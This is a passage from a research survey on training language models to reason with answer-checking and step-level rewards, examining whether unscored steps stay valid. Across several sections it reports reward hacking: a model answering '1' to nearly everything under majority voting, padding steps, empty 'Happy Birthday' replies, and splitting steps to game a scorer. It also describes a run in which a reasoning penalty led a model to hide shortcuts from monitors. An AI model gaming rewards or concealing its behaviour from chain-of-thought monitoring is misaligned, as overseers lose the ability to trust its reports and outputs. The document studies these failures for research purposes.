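Suppose one earlier token has a ratio of 0.0001, the other earlier ratios are 1, and the current token has a ratio of 0.9. GRPO weights the current token's update by 0.9, although the model would now reach this position only one ten-thousandth as often. Including the earlier ratios would give a weight of 0.00009. GRPO therefore keeps suppressing a continuation that the model already rarely produces, and gradient coupling can also suppress similar text in good answers.

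This experiment shows that masking can protect a model, but its conditions were extreme. Normal training refreshes its answers much more often, so such triggers should be rarer. The final method, μ-GRPO, masks the whole answer once a trigger appears. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average.

### A stable run can still be incoherent

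Avoiding collapse does not guarantee coherence. Random or repetitive text is incoherent, but a model can also become incoherent while keeping its accuracy if it omits definitions that later steps rely on, as in the earlier example of the red cards. Conversely, a collapsed model could write short, coherent arguments that are wrong.

Wang, Li, YSS, Tian and their colleagues mainly measured accuracy or reward, along with things such as answer length, entropy and gradient size. None of their main experiments checked whether each step still had the premises it depended on. Their stable runs are good evidence that training on selected tokens can preserve a model's ability to reach correct answers, but only indirect evidence about the reasoning that leads to those answers.

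### Masking only the answer

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, masked the final answer and assigned credit only to the reasoning. They trained without an answer key. A common substitute for a key is *majority voting*, in which the model answers a question several times and training rewards the most common answer.

This reward is easy to exploit. During training with majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to nearly every question. That answer was correct only about 2.4% of the time, but the reward rose almost to the maximum because the model's answers all agreed. In one example, a model correctly derived −5/3 and then gave 1 as its final answer.

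Ye and colleagues masked the tokens inside the answer box by setting their advantage to zero. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the answer's share of the votes, and added votes by asking the model to compare pairs of solutions. For all three models, average scores on nine benchmarks came within 0.7 points of the scores from training with a real answer key. When they removed only the mask, the collapse returned.

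With partial masks, training remained stable when answer tokens got 25% of the usual credit from the vote, slowly deteriorated at 50% and quickly collapsed at 75%. These thresholds probably do not apply to RLVR, since a proper checker would not reward a model for answering "1" to everything.

The study also measured how far the masked answer tokens drifted from the reference model. Their KL divergence rose sharply under majority voting but stayed low with the mask. According to the paper's appendix, the mask also removed the KL penalty from these tokens, so they stayed close to the reference without any loss term applied to them. Answers are an easy case, however, because they are short and the model can usually copy them from the preceding line.

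Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the answer still depends on the trained parameters through the model's internal state after the reasoning. They argue that the model can make its answers agree only by reasoning better, since collapsing the whole chain would bring a large KL penalty. But the model could end its reasoning with "so the answer is 1" and copy the 1 into the box. That sentence lies outside the mask and is short enough that the penalty would be small. The stable training runs are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

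Unlike the other four studies, this one rated the reasoning directly. An evaluator read solutions to AIME 2025 problems without seeing the answer key. Compared with majority voting, the full method raised the rating for correctness from 78% to 89%, and the rating for whether the reasoning supported the answer from 50% to 80%. The comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because the full method also used a different reward. In the main tests, the model trained with the full method solved only 2.5% of these problems, so the 89% correctness rating cannot mean that most of its solutions were right from beginning to end.

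## Process supervision of every step

Process supervision scores every step of a reasoning chain, whereas masking leaves most steps without credit. If unscored steps drift because nothing corrects them, scoring every step should prevent the drift. The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second language model trained to judge reasoning steps, so the result depends on what that model has learned to reward.

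### How a scorer learns to judge steps

The training data are solutions written by a language model and split into steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people mark the first step with a major mistake. Every earlier step got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label after each step from the question and the text so far. The model outputs a probability that everything up to that point is right. Their small training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

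An *outcome reward model* learns from labels that are easier to collect than separate judgments of each step. Every step of a solution gets the same label, which depends only on whether the final answer was right.

A developer can use either scorer to choose among finished answers. The language model writes many solutions, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees the top-ranked one. The developer can also use the scores as training rewards, so that each update makes high-scoring steps more likely.

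Scoring mistakes do much more harm in training than in choosing among solutions. Picking the best of 100 solutions can make a particular solution at most 100 times as likely as before, but training has no such limit. If the scorer overrates some kind of step, each update makes that kind of step more common, so more and more of the model's text is scored wrongly.

### Faulty reasoning behind correct answers

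Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K's school math problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how many answers were wrong and how many solutions with a correct answer contained at least one faulty step, according to human raters. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning, generating up to 96 candidates, keeping some, and training the model to imitate those.

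| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, then rewards for the answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt, then rewards for the answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for the answer | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
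| Imitation, then rewards for the answer | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first and third rows have similar accuracy, but the model that learned only from answers had a much higher rate of faulty reasoning. When the model had already imitated human solutions, rewarding answers raised that rate only slightly, from 11.4% to 12.1%. This fits the expectation that sound reasoning learned in earlier training can survive outcome rewards. Most of the fall to under 4% came from using a reward model to choose the solution.

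Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. On short school problems, checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

The rates are also noisy, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters found it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough. The rates in the last three rows are too close to rank.

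### Eight hundred thousand labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to the harder MATH benchmark with models based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection reduced the data needed by a factor of about 2.6.

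They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities $p_k$ that its steps were correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k.$$

With $p_k = 0.99$ at every step, a 20-step solution scores 0.82 and a 100-step solution scores 0.37, so extra steps can only lower the score.

The process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison at a smaller scale, training both kinds of model on the same solutions and using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again outperformed outcome supervision.

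These results all concern choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they counted correct answers rather than valid steps.

Process rewards have since had less success in training. Many developers replaced expensive human labels with success rates from sampled continuations, which measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is valid. A scorer trained on these labels can rate a miracle step highly. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Training on checked answers became the usual approach.

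### A theorem about total reward

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether step rewards are needed in principle. Suppose each of the $H$ steps in a chain has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total. It can consider a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions and choose the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the total that the fitted function $\hat r$ predicts. With $n$ chains of data, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

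$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm designed for process supervision. The extra cost is polynomial in the length of the chain, not exponential. It can still be large, because keeping this bound fixed for a chain ten times as long takes 1,000 times as much data.

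The factor $C$, which expresses the coverage assumption, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data took it. If the new policy takes a step that never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Earlier analyses often required coverage of whole chains, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose the data policy chooses at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The new policy produces the chain of all first options $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often as the data policy did. But if the state does not record earlier choices, the new policy takes the first option at each step only twice as often, so $C$ is 2.

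In a language model, the state is the entire text so far, including earlier choices. The last state and action therefore identify the whole chain, so $C$ is a million after all. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, because learning from step rewards relies on the same coverage. But both guarantees may be of little use for long reasoning chains.

Coverage also explains an apparent conflict with Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Save the Good Prefix* that step information can exponentially reduce the number of samples needed. They consider a tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. For paths of $H$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, learning from answers alone takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while rewarding correct beginnings takes about $H$. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20. The model hardly ever finds a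 correct path here, whereas Jia and colleagues assume data that already cover the good paths.

Neither theorem shows that outcome training makes each step valid. The bound above concerns the total, and different step rewards can have the same total. If two steps always occur together and their true rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 fit the data equally well.

A more basic problem is that Jia and colleagues assume the observed total is the sum of the true step rewards, as when a teacher marks each step but reports only the total. An answer checker scores only the final answer, so no amount of data from it would reveal the sign slip in the earlier absolute-value example.

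### Mixing step rewards and answer rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, measured validity directly. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO, running five epochs for each reward. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions but validity on only 45.

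| Reward | Accuracy | Share of valid chains | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 |

The most accurate model wrote the fewest valid chains, and an error analysis by GPT-4o found frequent contradictions in its long chains. The paper's abstract contradicts the validity figures by crediting training on steps alone with higher validity. Two other mixtures, with 50% and 10% weight on the steps, were less accurate, at 57.4% and 49.3%.

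With 45 questions, the shares correspond to 25, 18, 10 and 27 valid chains. The best mixture beat the untrained model by two questions, which is no evidence of an improvement. Its lead over training on steps alone is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but each result comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different result.

The reward was also less precise than the term "process reward" suggests. The paper's formula combines the step scores into one number for the whole answer, so under GRPO a wrong step in a mostly correct chain gets the same credit as the steps around it. A step can also match a reference calculation without following from the previous step.

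### Why adding up step scores invites padding

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of future rewards. Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, for a total of 2.9. If the model adds ten harmless remarks that each score 0.9, the total rises to 11.9 even though the solution is no better.

Cheng and colleagues observed a related failure with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their scorer gave high marks to steps that planned a solution and low marks to mistakes in carrying it out, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

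They replaced the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In the example, the first three steps each have a return of 0.3 and the fourth has zero. Padding changes nothing, because a chain is only as good as its worst step. The program actually uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each reward by

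$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

with $T = 0.1$. The total is then 0.306 before padding and 0.320 after it, so a small incentive remains.

Using the minimum loses much of the detail that process rewards were supposed to provide. All steps up to the worst one get the same return, and later steps get none from the scorer, however good or bad they are.

Process rewards alone still brought the model to 49.3%, against 48.3% with answer checks, and runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. At update 270, however, the process reward climbed while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rated such openings highly because it processes text from left to right and so could not take into account that no solution would follow.

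Better scorers might catch this particular trick, but a reward for validity alone will always be vulnerable to this kind of trick, because a chain that makes no claims contains no false ones. Training also needs a reward for reaching the answer.

Cheng and colleagues added answer checks for a tenth of the training problems. This prevented the empty replies, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. But one benchmark, AMC23, accounted for 4.5 points of the five-point lead over training with answer checks alone. In another run on a different base model, they doubled the process rewards. Training collapsed within five updates after long, repetitive answers began to pass the answer check.

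Other details of the calculation created other loopholes. When the researchers subtracted a baseline for each step instead of each token, longer solutions received a larger penalty, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as a single step.

### Making each reward depend on earlier steps

Another way to remove the incentive for padding is to make every reward zero or negative. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a scorer to estimate $h_t$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ given that it has not gone wrong before. The step's reward is

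$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t).$$

If $h$ is 0.05, 0.50 and 0.10 for three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11. They sum to −0.85, which is the logarithm of 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43, the estimated chance that the whole chain is right. An extra step can't raise this sum, so the formula alone would favour writing very little. The scorer therefore has to mark an unfinished solution as wrong.

When Zhang and colleagues trained with ordinary process reward models, rewards rose while accuracy fell and answers became long and repetitive. Training with conditional rewards stayed stable. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.9% with an ordinary process reward model, 43.7% with answer checks, 48.5% with conditional rewards and 49.7% with conditional rewards plus answer checks.

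These results are strong evidence of accuracy but weaker evidence of validity, because the loss treats every step in a training solution as correct when the final answer is correct. The scorer would therefore learn to accept a sign error that didn't change the answer, as well as miracle steps.

### Rewarding the correct beginning of a wrong answer

In VPPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, the scorer only has to find the first wrong step of a failed solution, and training then rewards part of the text before that step. Finding the first wrong step is a task with a clear right answer, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench already test scorers on it.

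Failed solutions usually contain correct steps that can be rewarded. Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. This comparison favors the continuations, because the model had 1,024 of them per problem (32 from each of the 32 failed attempts) but only 32 attempts from scratch.

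Tokens in a correct answer get a reward of 1, tokens in the chosen beginning of a wrong answer get 0.5, and all others get 0. The program then subtracts the group mean from each token's reward. For example, in a group of four answers, one might be correct, a second might have a chosen beginning that makes up 60% of its tokens, and the other two might go wrong immediately. Their average rewards are 1, 0.3, 0 and 0, so the group mean is 0.325. Tokens in the correct answer then get +0.675, those in the chosen beginning get +0.175, and all others get −0.325.

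If two of the four answers had been correct, the mean would be 0.575 and the good beginning would get −0.075. For a model that had already been fine-tuned, Liu and colleagues raised such negative values to zero, which would leave the beginning unscored.

When the researchers rewarded all the text before the first error, the model learned to exploit the way the program recognised steps, which was by the literal markers "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. By splitting a large faulty step into many small ones, the model could put most of its text before the error. The researchers then stopped rewarding the last tokens before the error, as many as the question contained, and the number of steps fell substantially.

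With this correction, VPPO beat GRPO by 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 points on three models, averaged over eight benchmarks, and took about 10% longer to run. Mixing the scorer's average rating into the outcome reward did worse than plain GRPO on all three models. Using the scorer only to locate errors therefore worked better than rewarding high ratings.

VPPO does not examine correct answers, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is as safe as under GRPO.

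### The visible error and the original one

The first error in a chain can be hard to find. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and a model has to find the original price. It writes that 20% of 40 is 8, so the original price was $48. It then checks this and finds that 20% off $48 gives $38.40, not $40. The mistake is in the first step, which took 20% of the discounted price instead of the original price, but the arithmetic there is correct and the contradiction appears only in the check. If the scorer marks the check as the first error, training rewards the original mistake and penalizes the step that exposed it.

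*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PRO. For each block of reasoning, a language model judges whether the earlier text supports it and whether it supports the next block. Where the two judgements disagree, PRO examines the passage in smaller pieces. It then shortlists possible sources of the error, rewrites each one and tests whether the inconsistency goes away. The researchers also prove that a verifier that judges only whether the earlier text supports each block must miss some of these mismatches.

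On 400 school mathematics solutions, PRO located the first error up to 5.8 points more often than a forward-only verifier, though with one language model it showed no gain. On medical reasoning the gain was larger, at 8 to 15 points, but PRO still found the right step in only 27% to 42% of the faulty chains. It also raised more false alarms about sound chains.

Length made the task much harder. On an artificial arithmetic task, PRO's score fell from 98.4% on the smallest problems to 56.5% on the largest, and the forward verifier's fell from 99.4% to 46.6%. Reasoning chains of thousands of tokens are likely to be harder still. Samanta and colleagues had the same difficulty with SRPO's restart points. Wang and colleagues tested PRO only as a verifier, so its effect on training is unknown. The tokens that VPPO leaves unrewarded before the detected error may give some protection, but only if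 the original mistake is close to that error.

### Rewarding coherence directly

A developer could also reward coherence itself. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, scored whole chains on three properties, weighting the model's confidence in its own text at 0.1, the relevance of the reasoning to the question and answer at 0.2, and coherence at 0.7.

The researchers first used the score to choose among finished answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 67.2% with random choice to 78.6%, and using the coherence score alone gave nearly identical accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was less than one point. They then trained models to prefer the highest-scoring of 20 answers over the lowest-scoring one, without using the correct answers. Llama's accuracy rose by 8.8 points on MATH500 and 7.1 points on a code benchmark, although the training questions came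 from neither benchmark.

"Coherence" has a broader meaning here than in Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, because the score comes from a general 70-billion-parameter reward model that rates consistency, fluency and overall quality. Fluent text can still use a number that nothing before it explains. The score also covers the whole chain, so it doesn't assign credit to particular steps. The results show that rewarding good-looking reasoning can improve answers, but the evidence that it repaired flawed reasoning is mainly individual cases.

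### When the penalty reaches the written reasoning

Padding and empty replies are easy to spot once someone reads the output. A model can also satisfy a scorer by leaving something out, which is much harder to notice.

In 2026, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed this rise and thought the penalty had worked. Google cites the incident to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

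This was one training run, and it penalized shortcuts, not invalid mathematics. A wrong line of algebra is visible in the text, so a scorer can in principle catch it, and the model can avoid the penalty only by writing correct algebra or omitting the line. With a shortcut, the text is only evidence of what the model is doing, and training can remove that evidence while the behaviour continues. A reward for valid steps can therefore produce a chain that passes every check even though the model reached its answer in some other way.

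## Whether unscored steps stay valid and affect the answer

Several experiments have examined what training on checked answers alone does to the individual steps, and their results seem to conflict.

### Small error rates over long chains

Suppose a solution needs 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that every step is right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If accuracy per step drops to 99.8%, that chance falls to about 14%. Even a slight drop in accuracy on unscored steps would therefore ruin many long solutions. Checking the final answer would reveal the drop only if the answer depends on those steps.

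Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless chain falls to $s$ after about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For $s = 0.5$, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, because neither assumption holds in practice.

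### When the model corrects itself

Let $c$ be the share of errors that the model repairs in time, and $d$ the share of correct steps that it spoils while reviewing them. The failure rate per step is then

$$(1-p)(1-c) + p\,d.$$

With $p = 0.999$, a review that repairs nine errors in ten raises the chance of success over 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%. If the review also spoils one correct step in a thousand, the chance drops to 33%, slightly lower than with no review. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends counting both repaired errors and spoiled answers. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

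Models that act through software tools get outside feedback, such as error messages. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors in such runs and found that the model recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, or 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. A repair rate of 56.8% would raise the 37% to about 65%, but a model doing algebra gets no error messages.

Correction also depends on what information about the error the text contains. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped models that had entered a wrong value partway through a task, such as filling in a weekly plan, and let another model continue. Adding a note that identified the wrong entry and gave the correct value raised the share of the next few entries that ended up right from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history so that the first model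 seemed to have entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though the correct value was visible. The two edits differed in several ways, so it is uncertain why their effects differed.

Coherence can even hinder correction. If a model writes 47 instead of 74 and then uses 47 consistently, every later step relies on something already stated and may be calculated correctly, but the answer is wrong. *FoE* (2026) describes how wrong results in a reasoning chain multiply as later steps reuse them.

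### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers checked each addition against the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake did not count again. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

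To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they also got worse as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way.

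Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. But their new reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, and the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, whereas the earlier steps in a single chain remain in the model's context.

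Errors cluster within chains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Some of this difference may arise because hard problems cause several errors each. The higher error rate after a wrong step makes it harder for a chain to recover from an error, but it doesn't lower the chance of a flawless chain, which depends only on the error rate when all previous steps are correct.

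Length alone may also cause errors. In an exploratory analysis in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the error rate rose from about 0.1% to over 1% after step 200, even in runs with no earlier errors. This evidence is weak because only five late errors occurred on each of the two machines used.

Newer measurements suggest that reasoning may not fully cure self-conditioning. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which the models' own earlier replies appeared to contain wrong answers. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on spatial reasoning. Gemini did worse on the spatial problems even when allowed 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

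Nam and colleagues also trained three small models. Ordinary RLVR did little to protect them against wrong answers in the conversation. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the training prompts, accuracy in such conversations was 43% higher than with ordinary RLVR, averaged over models and tasks. The reward still depended only on the final answer, so outcome training can teach a model to resist bad text if the training includes such text. But the models did not reliably become better at correcting their own failed attempts.

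### Fewer detected errors on school problems

The experiments above measure how errors spread. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) studied whether outcome training makes the steps themselves better or worse. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO, then had GPT-4o translate its solutions into formal logic and check them for false premises, misapplied rules (including missing steps), arithmetic mistakes and bad formatting. They called a solution coherent if it had none of these errors, which is stricter than Lee and Hockenmaier's definition.

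On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the base model. The 0% follows from the definition, since the researchers counted a solution as coherent only if its answer was right. The comparison is more informative on problems that both models solved, where the trained model was consistently more coherent, reaching up to 96%.

Even this result depends on a poor judge. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 57.8% of a set of human-annotated solutions. Half of those solutions had no errors, so a judge that never found an error would have scored about 50%. Samineni and colleagues rightly warn that more consistent steps don't establish a valid argument. Palandye and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a model of the same size and found fewer valid chains after answer-only training, but they used just 45 questions. Neither study settles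 how answer-only training affects the validity of reasoning on GSM8K.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues have the best evidence that rewarding final answers improves reasoning. Their theorem assumes that a sound chain is more likely to reach the right answer (probability $\alpha$) than a flawed one (probability $\beta$). They attribute this gap to knowledge and logic the model learned in pretraining.

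To test the idea, they introduced a metric called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". Unlike ordinary pass@K, it counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

Suppose three of four solutions have the right answer, but only one of those three also has sound reasoning. Any two of the four include a right answer, so pass@2 is 100%. CoT-Pass@2, which also requires sound reasoning, is 50% because only half of the possible pairs include the sound solution.

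Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at every AIME problem. The base model caught up on pass@K as K increased, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On a problem about a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin, the base model assumed the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point somewhere else, but still got the correct answer, 480, by luck.

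The advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could find sound solutions given enough attempts. There was no advantage on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike those used in training. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of reasoning three times, and the researchers inspected some of its verdicts by hand. Training did not use these verdicts as a reward, so it did not directly encourage reasoning that would mislead the judge, but the judge could still have missed subtle errors.

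The researchers also repeated the DAPO training and followed the questions that the model learned to answer correctly almost every time. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose, but after 400 training steps its median was still only about 0.7. On a typical question, roughly three in ten correct solutions still contained reasoning that the judge rejected. (Uesato and colleagues had found such hidden faults in solutions to school problems that people checked.)

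Further training on these questions can't directly remove the faults, because groups with only right answers provide no training signal. In terms of the theorem, flawed and sound chains now both always reach the right answer, so $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

The rejected chains may still have improved, since a long chain could go from five errors to one and still fail an all-or-nothing judgment. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on solutions from different stages of training, later solutions generally produced better AIME scores, even if the judge had found errors in them.

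### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain can be valid and still have nothing to do with how the model found its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues developed two measures to study this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

*Causal importance* measures how much the model's answer depends on the text it wrote. The program cuts the chain off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after $k$ of $T$ tokens, then

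$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. If the answer already has a probability of 0.9 before any reasoning and stays there, the measure is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second, it is about 0.27 in bits. The measure uses whatever answer the model gave, so wrong reasoning can also be causally important. It also depends on when the answer becomes likely, so a useful calculation scores lower if the model spends many more tokens checking it.

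*Sufficiency* tests whether another reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. The program deletes the answer from the chain and prompts a second model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the reasoning to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. The chain is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including ciphers, geometry, sudoku and matrix operations. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

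The model learned to write out slopes and line equations on the geometry task. On the matrix task, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. By the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

The researchers then trained models to answer with no reasoning at all. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. Both measures were therefore low mainly on tasks that didn't require written reasoning.

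### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They first trained the model to imitate the reasoning in a few solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. They then ran ordinary RLVR, with no reward for the reasoning.

| Example solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
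| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Sufficiency kept rising during RLVR even though no reward depended on it. This supports the expectation that good habits can survive without being rewarded directly, provided the model starts with a usable method. In the main experiment too, tasks with high initial sufficiency tended to end with high sufficiency (rank correlation 0.62).

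The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds either the causal importance or the sufficiency of each chain to its outcome reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but sufficiency also improved when the researchers measured it after removing any paraphrase of the question.

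The added rewards made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common, but the wording was less varied than after imitation. A model could also earn a higher causal importance reward by delaying its key calculation, because the measure is higher when the answer becomes likely late in the chain. The paper does not test for this side effect.

### When a task needs written reasoning

The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can reconcile most of these findings. Suppose half the chains are sound. On a hard problem, sound chains might succeed 80% of the time and flawed ones 10%, which gives sound chains an average advantage of +0.70. On a task the model can do without written reasoning, the success rates might be 95% and 93%, which gives an advantage of only +0.04. The pressure towards sound reasoning is about 17 times weaker in the second case, and chance or a preference for short text could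 easily outweigh it.

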